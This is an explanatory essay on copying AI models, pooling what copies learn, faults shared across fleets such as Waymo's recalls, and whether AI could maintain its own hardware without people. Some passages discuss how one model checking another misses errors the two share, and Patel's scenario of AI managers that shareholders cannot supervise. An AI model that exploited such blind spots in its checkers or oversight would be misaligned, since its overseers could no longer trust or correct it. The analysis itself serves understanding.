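In September 2026, OpenAI demonstrated copying on a large scale. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company heard a rumour on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, had been solved. OpenAI then put a new internal model to work on all those still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, with speeds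 that grow without limit.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work. One copy running nonstop would have needed a century to do the same, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed 440 years. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 a second each. That is about a seven-hundredth of the 90 trillion tokens in the example above, though the 130 billion doesn't include the tokens the agents read.

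OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems, and the programmer Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $7.40 for each hour an agent worked. The true cost may be quite different, since the internal model was more capable than Astra and a public price includes a profit.

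Coordinating the 10,000 copies was harder than starting them. If they had all received the same instructions, many would probably have repeated one another's work. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that the equations can fail and others tried to prove that they never do. Later it used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. It is unclear whether 100,000 agents would have finished sooner. The economist Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarised by Epoch AI, that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could limit what even millions of virtual researchers achieve.

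OpenAI also made two changes during the run, neither of which required new hardware. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the company moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. When a further trained version of the model became available, it switched the agents to that version.

### A blueprint can be copied for nothing too

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it separates AI from tractors, because a tractor's blueprint is as easy to copy as a model's weights. Economists call designs such as the blueprint or the baker's recipe non-rival, meaning that one person's use of a design leaves no less of it for others. For both tractors and AI, the design is free to copy, but the equipment that does the work costs money. On this view, premise 1 is true of designs in general, including one as old as the wheel.

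The sceptic is right about the file, but AI models differ from tractors in how a new design gets into use. Every improved tractor has to be built from new steel, while chips that are already running can switch to an improved model in seconds or minutes. They can do this because they are general-purpose, at least within AI, and multiply and add whatever numbers an operator loads. The same chips can also serve different companies. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

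Player pianos worked the same way. They played whatever tune was punched into a paper roll, so a town with a hundred pianos could play a new tune on all of them the evening the rolls arrived. But if every piano was already in use, the new tune had to replace an old one, and a hundred-and-first simultaneous performance needed another piano.

All software, including spreadsheets, differs from tractors in that it is easy to copy and its hardware can switch quickly between jobs. On cost, AI is closer to the tractor than the spreadsheet is, because each agent occupies part of an expensive chip for as long as it works, while a spreadsheet runs on a laptop that would otherwise be doing very little. AI differs from the spreadsheet in the kind of work the hardware can switch to. No earlier program could, within a week, switch a building full of chips to the work of 10,000 competent mathematicians.

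### When the spare chips run out

Switching chips from one use to another can add only a limited amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Taking over every other AI chip would have given them about three to five times as much as before, but they could have done this only once, and the other users would have objected.

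Once all the idle chips are in use, another copy of the same model needs more hardware, and the comparison with the tractor is fair again. Few chips are idle even now. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens, but Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

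The tightest limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Li and Bye base their whole estimate on this supply because it limits how many AI chips can be made. Long agent sessions make the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis explains that these sessions strain high-bandwidth memory so much that operators have to move part of each session's working memory to ordinary memory chips or disks. Downing links the rereading in these sessions to the shortage of ordinary memory, which phones and laptops also need.

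Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. American investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. A low cost per copy can add up to sums like these if there are enough copies, but supplying the world with spreadsheet software never required spending on this scale.

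Building more chips takes time, which affects how fast an AI economy could grow, but the number of copies can rise faster than the number of chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. His index also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

The price of reaching a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen even faster, by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI. That makes it about 13 times cheaper each year. No tractor maker has ever cut the steel needed per tractor at that rate. Part of the fall comes from smaller models that match the results of older, larger ones and can run on existing chips. A company whose data centres are full can therefore still add copies if last year's quality is good enough. To run more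 copies of its best model, it has to take chips away from other uses or wait for new ones.

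## Learning and faults shared across a fleet

Geoffrey Hinton rests much of his case on premise 2, that what one copy of an AI system learns can reach all the others. A person's knowledge lies in the connections of one brain, and no other brain is wired quite the same way, so people can't pass those connections on. A teacher has to put the knowledge into words, and the pupil has to work out from the words what to change. In an abstract on digital and biological intelligence, Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

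Two copies of a digital model have the same weights, so a change that improves one also improves the other. Thousands of copies can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights, which gives every copy the benefit of all the data.

In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, Hinton compared how much information people and copies of an AI model can share. He measured it in bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question. A sentence conveys perhaps 100 bits, and people in conversation exchange about ten bits a second at best. Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits every time they share. Hinton concluded that the copies are billions of times better at sharing than people, though his abstract for the University of Bristol gives the figure as millions.

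These numbers measure the size of the messages, but a large message can contain little new information. A photograph of a handwritten note takes up millions of bits, but a reader learns no more from it than from the note itself. Suppose that training takes a million rounds of sharing, with a trillion bits exchanged in each, for a total of 10¹⁸ bits. A trillion weights, at 16 bits each, can hold only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so on average no more than 16 million bits from each round can remain at the end. That limit is equal to 160,000 of Hinton's sentences, which is still an enormous advantage, but "billions" is too high for what the copies retain.

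### How copies average what they learn

The averaging takes one line of arithmetic, which the computers repeat at every step of training:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here w stands for the model's weights, and the arrow means that new values replace the old ones. Each of the n copies has its own share of the data, which copy i uses to calculate a gradient, gᵢ. The gradient has one number for each weight, giving how quickly the model's error would rise if that weight increased. The sign Σ adds up the n gradients, and dividing by n gives their average. The learning rate, η, is a small number that the developer chooses to control how far the weights move. The minus sign makes them move in the direction that lowers the error.

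Suppose a weight is 2.00 and the learning rate η is 0.01. Four copies process different passages, and their gradients for this weight are 3, 1, −1 and 5. The average is 2, so the weight becomes 1.98 in all four copies. The third copy would have raised the weight if trained alone, but the average gradient is positive. The copies are still identical after the update, so they can repeat the process at the next step.

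A single copy that read all four passages would have ended up with exactly the same weight. More generally, if each copy averages its gradient over b examples, then the average across n copies is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} g_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{b} g_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient from the j-th example that copy i reads. The right-hand side is the gradient of one learner that reads nb examples. So the n copies amount to a single learner with a larger batch, which is the engineers' word for the examples that go into one step.

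### Why extra copies help less and less

A model that reads n times as much at each step learns less than n times as fast. A pollster who asks 1,000 voters instead of 10 gets a much better estimate, but asking 100,000 instead of 10,000 hardly changes the result. Similarly, the gradient from a batch estimates G, the average gradient over all the data. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² around G, the average over B examples has variance σ²/B.

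To see what this costs, assume that the error curves equally in every direction and that the developer chooses the best learning rate for each batch size. The average progress from one step, as a share of the most that any step could achieve, is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + B_c/B} \qquad \text{where} \qquad B_c = \frac{\sigma^2}{|G|^2}$$

If the critical batch size $B_c$ is 1,000 examples, a step with a batch of 100 makes 9% of the possible progress, a batch of 1,000 makes 50%, and a batch of 10,000 makes 91%. If each copy contributes one example, going from 100 copies to 1,000 makes each step more than five times as useful, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 makes each step only about 9% more useful.

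Researchers at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that the critical batch size for their largest language models reached one to two million tokens. If each copy reads 2,000 tokens per step, 500 to 1,000 copies can reach it. The critical size rises during training. At first, the model learns the same things from almost any text, such as common words and spelling, so a few examples give a good estimate of how the weights should change. Later, the remaining errors are subtler, and individual examples shift the weights in different directions.

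Hinton accepts that one very fast copy could process much of today's data, such as images, by itself. But he expects sharing what copies learn to matter more for agents that act in the real world, because they cannot speed the world up. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has to wait for replies, however fast its chips are. If each negotiation takes a day, a thousand copies can gain in one day the experience that a single copy would need almost three years to collect.

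### What chatbots learn from one another

All of this happens during training. A chatbot usually calculates no gradients while answering customers. If a user tells it on Monday that a railway timetable has changed, the correction stays in that conversation's working memory, and on Tuesday another copy may give another user the old times.

Running copies can still exchange text. A developer can save notes for later conversations, and agents can pass ideas to one another in writing, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Humans share ideas this way too, but a model can read a long report in seconds, and ten thousand copies can read it at once.

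A lesson changes the model's weights only through fleet retraining. A fleet is all the running copies or vehicles that share one model and receive the same updates. In fleet retraining, the developer gathers data from many of them, trains one model on it and sends the result to all. People decide which data to use, remove private information and test the new model before they release it.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works, would remove much of the delay. The main obstacle is forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that stores a new fact can damage old ones. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts by ordinary retraining, and its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small part of the model's memory most specific to the new facts, the score fell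 by 11% and the model learned just as much. Developers can also prevent forgetting by mixing old data with the new, but this means repeating part of the original training.

Merging copies that have learned separately is a different problem. Suppose two small networks start from different random weights and both learn to tell cats from ducks. In one, the first unit of the middle layer detects fur and the second detects feathers. In the other, the order is reversed. If someone averages their weights, each unit responds to a mixture of fur and feathers, and the merged network may be unable to tell a cat from a duck.

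Copies that start from the same trained model keep their units in the same positions, so their changes can still be combined after they have trained separately for a while. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in 2023 with eight groups of machines that trained copies of one language model on different data. They combined the changes only once every 500 steps, and the resulting model was as good as if they had combined them at every step. By 2026, DeepSeek was training separate expert models in different fields and then combining them into one model, DeepSeek-V4. But these were planned stages of training, with chosen data and clear tests. Nobody has shown that thousands of copies can spend months in different jobs and then pool everything they have learned without loss.

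### A company staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes what a company might do if it could pool everything its AI workers learned. He imagines a Google staffed entirely by AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. The company could copy its best engineers, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge, or copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would replace all 30,000 middle managers.

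A central AI, "mega-Sundar", would sit above the other copies and learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision they see. It would keep producing smaller, specialised copies and absorbing what they learn. Patel expects this to take more than averaging gradients. The copies might also exchange written summaries or their internal activity, or someone might edit particular facts into the weights. He suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone, since one good decision might be worth billions.

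Patel takes his explanation of why this would matter from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy. A company made of software could reproduce its culture as well as its products. Patel does not think one company would necessarily absorb the whole economy, because a very large company could lose touch with what customers want, and profits and losses would still test its plans. He also expects shareholders to find such a company harder to supervise than today's companies, because the AI managers would know everything about it and the shareholders almost nothing.

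He is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right. Copying requires no new method once a sufficiently capable AI exists, though his claim that another copy "costs pennies" understates the price of running today's best models. At public prices, OpenAI's mathematical agents cost about $7.40 an hour. Merging requires solutions to forgetting and to incompatible changes. Without them, the company would have 30,000 excellent managers who all stopped learning on the same day and had to rely on written notes for anything later.

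### The car as a hard case

Patel compares mega-Sundar with Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. This makes the car a poor example of a tool that cannot pass on what it has learned.

Pooling is especially useful for rare events. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they were involved in 11 incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. If every vehicle was in service every day, that is one incident in about 16,000 days of driving. At that rate, a single car would have one such incident in about 45 years, and its owner would learn very little from it, while Waymo's engineers had one to study about every four days.

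A tractor company can also pool reports of broken gearboxes and design a stronger one, but tractors already built keep the weaker gearbox until somebody replaces it.

| Product | How it improves through use | What happens to units already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor gearbox | Engineers study failures and redesign it | A mechanic has to replace the part |
| Spreadsheet program | Programmers study complaints and rewrite the code | They all receive an update |
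| Spam filter | Its maker retrains it on messages that users mark as spam | They all receive an update |
| Driving software | Engineers change the code or retrain it on data from the fleet | They all receive an update |
| Chatbot | Its developer retrains it on selected conversations | Operators load the new weights |

All software, including spreadsheets, differs from mechanical parts because every copy can be updated. Unlike other software, learned software can also be trained on what its copies encounter, as spam filters were long before there were chatbots. The distinction in premise 2 therefore separates a driverless car's driving software from its brake pads, rather than AI from cars.

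Someone who counts all learned software as AI can accept this without giving up the premise. It only challenges the claim that recent chatbots are the first machines to share what they learn. But even with driving software, much of the sharing depends on people, who have to notice a pattern, find its cause and test a change.

### One fault in 3,067 cars

Updates can spread mistakes just as easily. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a version of its driving software that used a new method to predict what other road users intend to do. An older feature of the software kept Waymo's cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

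The older feature had never caused this before. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with the defect, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

A bad tractor design also affects every tractor built to it, but a tractor that leaves the factory without a design fault cannot acquire one years later. Waymo's cars had been stopping for school buses without this particular fault until an update introduced it across the fleet.

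The repair reached the whole fleet too. The first known incident was on 22 September, and 38 days later Waymo decided to send out a correction. Testing took another six days, and installation took twelve because Waymo updated the vehicles in stages. Waymo could have copied the file to all 3,067 cars faster, but a gradual release gives engineers a chance to notice a bad correction before every car has it. Most of the delay came from finding the cause and deciding what to do.

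A company can restrict a fleet faster than it can repair a fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the restriction covered all 3,791 vehicles while the company worked on a permanent remedy. A taxi company could not warn 3,791 human drivers that quickly and be sure they would all obey.

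A repair sent to every car may not work. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo installed a correction in every driverless vehicle by 29 June, but the 11 incidents of October and November happened after that. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States. Its new recall covered the entire fleet, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the remedy.

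The school-bus correction may also have failed. In November 2026 the regulator began to examine this because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the cars had the correction.

Sharing a model doesn't necessarily make cars more dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes. But it does change how the risk is spread. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of misreading a new road sign, independently of the others. On average 10 will misread it, and almost certainly fewer than 25 will. If 1,000 cars share one model with the same 1% chance, the average is also 10, but there is a 99% chance that no car misreads the sign and a 1% chance that they all do.

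An insurer can treat these two groups alike only if it ignores the worst case. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two drivers, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, and let p be each driver's chance of error. The variance of the share of drivers who make the mistake is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows, so insuring more drivers makes the total more predictable. If ρ is 1, extra drivers make no difference. For human drivers, ρ is somewhere in between, since they all find ice difficult and many share bad habits. For cars with the same software, it is much closer to 1, although they do not meet the same situations at the same moment.

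Waymo can send out a correction or a restriction because it owns every car in its fleet, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Whether a different model would notice

One defence against a shared fault is to have a second system check the first. Another copy of the same model is a poor checker. It may catch random slips, because language models choose their words partly at random, but it has the same errors stored in its weights. Companies therefore often use a different model as the checker, which helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

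The relevant quantity is the chance that both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If the errors are identical, 10% do, and the checker is useless.

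Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 models with public weights, on five sets of true and false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family, such as a large and a small version from one developer, and 0.26 between families. At these correlations, 4.2% and 3.3% of the false claims in the example above would get through, so switching to another family would help a little.

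The small benefit of using models from different families was unreliable in the experiment. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another kind of probe, the rate was lower for models from the same family, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they were related.

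*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had been guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be the same across models.

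Voting among models therefore helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which from the vote. A panel of nine leading models that judge other models' work provides only about two votes' worth of independent information, according to a 2026 study by Kohli that Gorbett and colleagues cite. There is less evidence that models share their most confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share some of them, but it compared the models on only 46 questions.

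If employers use the same hiring model, its errors could shut the same applicants out of every firm. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model with the same job description, they would produce the same ranking, and 75% would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random from those in the experiment, about 20% got none.

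Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester gives two models a pair of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose the models share errors on 10 pairs out of 100, and on 6 of those they accept both claims. The test finds those 6 but misses the other 4, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Without the right answers, a tester cannot distinguish those 4 from pairs on which both models are correct.

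## Repair, maintenance and dependence on people

When a memory chip fails in a data centre, a program can load the model's weights from a saved copy and continue on other chips. Somebody then has to replace the dead chip with one made in a factory. Premise 3, that AI systems can come to maintain and extend the hardware they run on, is true only if they can come to restore the software, replace the part and make the replacement. At present, programs do most of the restoring, people do most of the replacing, and making a new chip takes an industry spread over several continents.

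A living body can make its own replacement parts and put them in place, while a tractor can do neither. When a cut finger heals, for example, the body makes new skin out of food and grows it where the old skin was.

### Failures in a large training cluster

Large clusters break down often because they have so many parts. If a cluster has n parts that fail independently and each lasts T years on average, one fails about every T/n years. *MCCL* (2026) considers network links that last five years on average. In a cluster with 100,000 such links, one fails about every 26 minutes. A single failure usually stops the whole training run, because the chips have to combine their gradients at every step.

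Meta's paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 AI chips in the company's own clusters. With eight chips to a server, that is about nine interruptions a day. Hardware caused 78% of them. High-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, at 23%, while software bugs caused 7%.

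Meta expects a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a failure every 18 minutes. (*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes.) Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. Meta's engineers therefore divided the cluster into groups that each train a complete copy of the model, so that only the group with the failed chip has to restart. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

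Software does most of this work. One program collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which server the others are waiting for. When the engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the program identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Other software removes the faulty server and puts a spare in its place. This does not repair the faulty server, and it works only while spares remain.

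Some failures can be fixed without replacement hardware. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study of a 256-chip cluster, restarts could fix 73% of failures. Typical cases are a network link that drops out for a moment or an error confined to one small area of memory.

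Leto, the recovery system that the three built, can reconstruct numbers from a damaged area of memory. As a simplified example, if two areas hold 7 and 5, the system stores their sum, 12, in a third. If the area holding the 5 fails, subtracting 7 from 12 recovers the 5. Leto's actual code is more elaborate and can survive several losses at once. It recovers the numbers exactly but does not repair the damaged area. The chip stops using that area and continues with slightly less memory.

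People still handle the faults that are hardest to find. A damaged chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without crashing, and these errors then spread through the model. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such errors to seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion weights had jumped by more than ten million.

### Who replaces the parts

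Automation has shortened the delays around repairs more than the repairs themselves. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform with about 2,000 AI chips, where the average time to return a server to use fell from about 56 hours to 5 between March and August 2025. Much of the gain came from faster testing, but repairs still had to wait for outside firms to service the chips.

IBM has reported that 2% to 5% of its AI hardware fails each month and that many of the failures need repair by the supplier, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). These rates give a rough idea of how long a data centre would last without people. If each failure permanently disabled one server, a 2% monthly rate would reduce 1,000 servers to about 785 after one year and 300 after five. A 5% rate would reduce them to about 540 after one year and 46 after five. Restarts would bring some servers back into service, but the power supply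 would probably fail long before all the servers did.

Robots have begun to do a little of the physical work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported in September 2026 that Meta was testing several models at different sites, for jobs like switching servers off and on and connecting network cables. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) traces the story to whistleblowers who spoke to Wired. One worker feared that the robots could take over 80% of the work. That is a guess about a trial, but even if it is right, people would still have to do the other 20%. Each technician could look after five times as many servers, but Meta would still have to hire technicians when it built more.

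The robots need maintenance too, and so do the machines that make their spare parts.

### Closure

In 1980, a NASA summer study worked out how far a factory could supply itself. Its proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describe a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories out of lunar soil. Its ability to do so depended on closure, meaning whether the factory could produce all of its own parts and everything else it needed.

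The study divided closure into matter, energy and information. A factory could fall short on matter if it cannot make some part, on energy if it generates too little power, or on information if it needs instructions from people on Earth. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough. An AI model could help most directly with information. The 1980 team assumed that computers or human operators on Earth might have to supervise the factory, and a sufficiently capable model could take over that job without manufacturing any parts itself.

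Filling a gap in a factory's abilities can open new ones. A factory that cannot make ball bearings can add a machine for grinding them, but this machine has parts of its own, and the factory may be unable to make those. If each part adds more than one new part to the list on average, the list never ends. If each adds 0.9, a list of 1,000 parts grows to

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10{,}000$$

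and stops there. The arithmetic is the same as for the cold spreading through a school, with the same threshold at 1.

Freitas and Gilbreath's volume argues that a finite list must exist, because industry on Earth already makes all its own machines. But that industry includes people, and the study could not determine how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" might be.

The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each ton of new factory, and the last few per cent of closure required by far the most. The factory could supply more than 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 tons of soil. Supplying all of them would take 45 tons for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 tons for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. Iron and silicon are plentiful in lunar soil, but a factory that needs even a little of a very rare element has to process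 a lot of soil to get it.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90% to 96% closure was achievable. The rest would have to come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which weigh little but are hard to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. Importing chips may be sensible for a lunar factory, but chips are the main thing a self-copying AI system would need to produce. A system that made everything else could reach 99.9% closure by weight and still be unable to run another copy once its existing chips were full.

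### Why the last per cent matters

Suppose that a system makes a share c of each new unit itself and has to import the rest, 1 − c. A unit could be a robot, or a whole factory. If outsiders supply at most M units' worth of imports a year, the number n of new units a year has to satisfy

$$(1-c)\,n \le M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le \frac{M}{1-c}$$

At c = 0.99, the system can add at most 100 times M each year, however many units already exist to do the building. The population may compound while it is small and the imports are more than enough. Once its growth reaches the limit, it increases by a fixed amount each year, like the output of the yogurt dairy. The limit disappears only at c = 1, because the system then needs no imports.

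Wear makes the limit tighter. If a unit lasts L years, then in a population of N units about N/L wear out each year, and replacing them uses up imports too. The population stops growing when all the new units are replacements:

$$\frac{N}{L} = \frac{M}{1-c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_{\max} = \frac{ML}{1-c}$$

The table gives the results for robots that last ten years, when outsiders supply enough parts for ten complete robots a year.

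| Closure | Most new robots a year | Largest lasting population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | No limit from imports | No limit from imports |

Raising closure from 0.99 to 0.999 is a difference of degree, but raising it to 1 removes the limit, so full closure would be a difference in kind by the test of thresholds.

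The formula is weak because M need not stay fixed. People sell parts to anyone who pays, so a system that earned money could buy more every year. It could also salvage imported parts from worn-out units. The limit therefore applies only when people cannot or will not supply more. An economist may consider that a distant prospect, but it is the case that matters for whether AI systems could do without people.

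### Cotra's milestone

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, partly because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed. To keep going without people, an AI population would have to maintain the power stations, buildings and chips. To grow, it could begin by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. It would also have to replace any source of materials that ran out.

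The milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If a model could run a power station, but people still ran all the power stations by hand, the AI population might not survive the loss of those people. Cotra counts this as an advantage of her definition. She expects companies to automate as soon as they can, and she expects regulation, habit and physical obstacles to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years.

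Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. In his debate with Cotra, he said his median was fifty years and put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need in order to maintain itself, from self-repair to the supply of spare parts, and concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. But the difficulty ratings behind this conclusion came from asking language models, on a scale whose top level meant "over a century". The ratings reflect what chatbots in 2024 tended to write about the subject, and are much weaker evidence than arguments about particular obstacles.

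### Robot hands

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their control software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars, while Lee puts more of the blame on their bodies. The disagreement matters a great deal because an update can improve the software of existing robots but not their hands.

A human hand has a dense array of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but that picking up a fragile object is hard because the robot has to apply just the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels, and so cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch.

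One reply is that robots do not need to copy the human hand. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the car can also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A robot could combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Lee himself pointed out that people could redesign machines to suit clumsy robots, for example by giving them bigger knobs, though this would work better in a new data centre than in a fifty-year-old mine.

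Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand today for $100 million. If so, the problem is mostly cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, someone has to invent it first, which is much harder to forecast.

### Durability and the number of robots

Lee's strongest doubts are about wear. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

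Frequent repairs can take up much of a robot fleet's working time. Suppose a robot works for 40 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 10 hours of another robot's time. The robots then spend a quarter of their working hours repairing each other. If each repair takes 40 hours, they have no time left for anything else. With shorter repairs, the fleet can maintain itself and do some other work, provided it has the parts. If repairs take longer than 40 hours, the fleet cannot keep itself running, however many robots it has.

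The number of robots a factory can keep in service equals its yearly output multiplied by their average lifespan in years. A factory that made 50,000 robots a year would sustain 500,000 if they lasted ten years, but fewer than a thousand if they lasted a week and nobody could repair them.

Output of humanoid robots has risen quickly since 2025, though the counts vary widely. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the research firm IDC put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at nearly 25,000, up 432%. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000. The firms may define "humanoid" or "shipment"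 differently.

It is also unclear what the robots do after delivery. The Chinese report describes "routine deployment" at scale. A news story from the same week, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), says manufacturers are using robots on trial factory lines, which sounds much more tentative.

In the debate, Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, "even if they're not amazing", would be a sign that he was wrong. By that standard, the 2026 figures favour Cotra. But Lee also wanted to see falling costs and easier repairs, and shipment figures do not measure either of these or how long the robots last.

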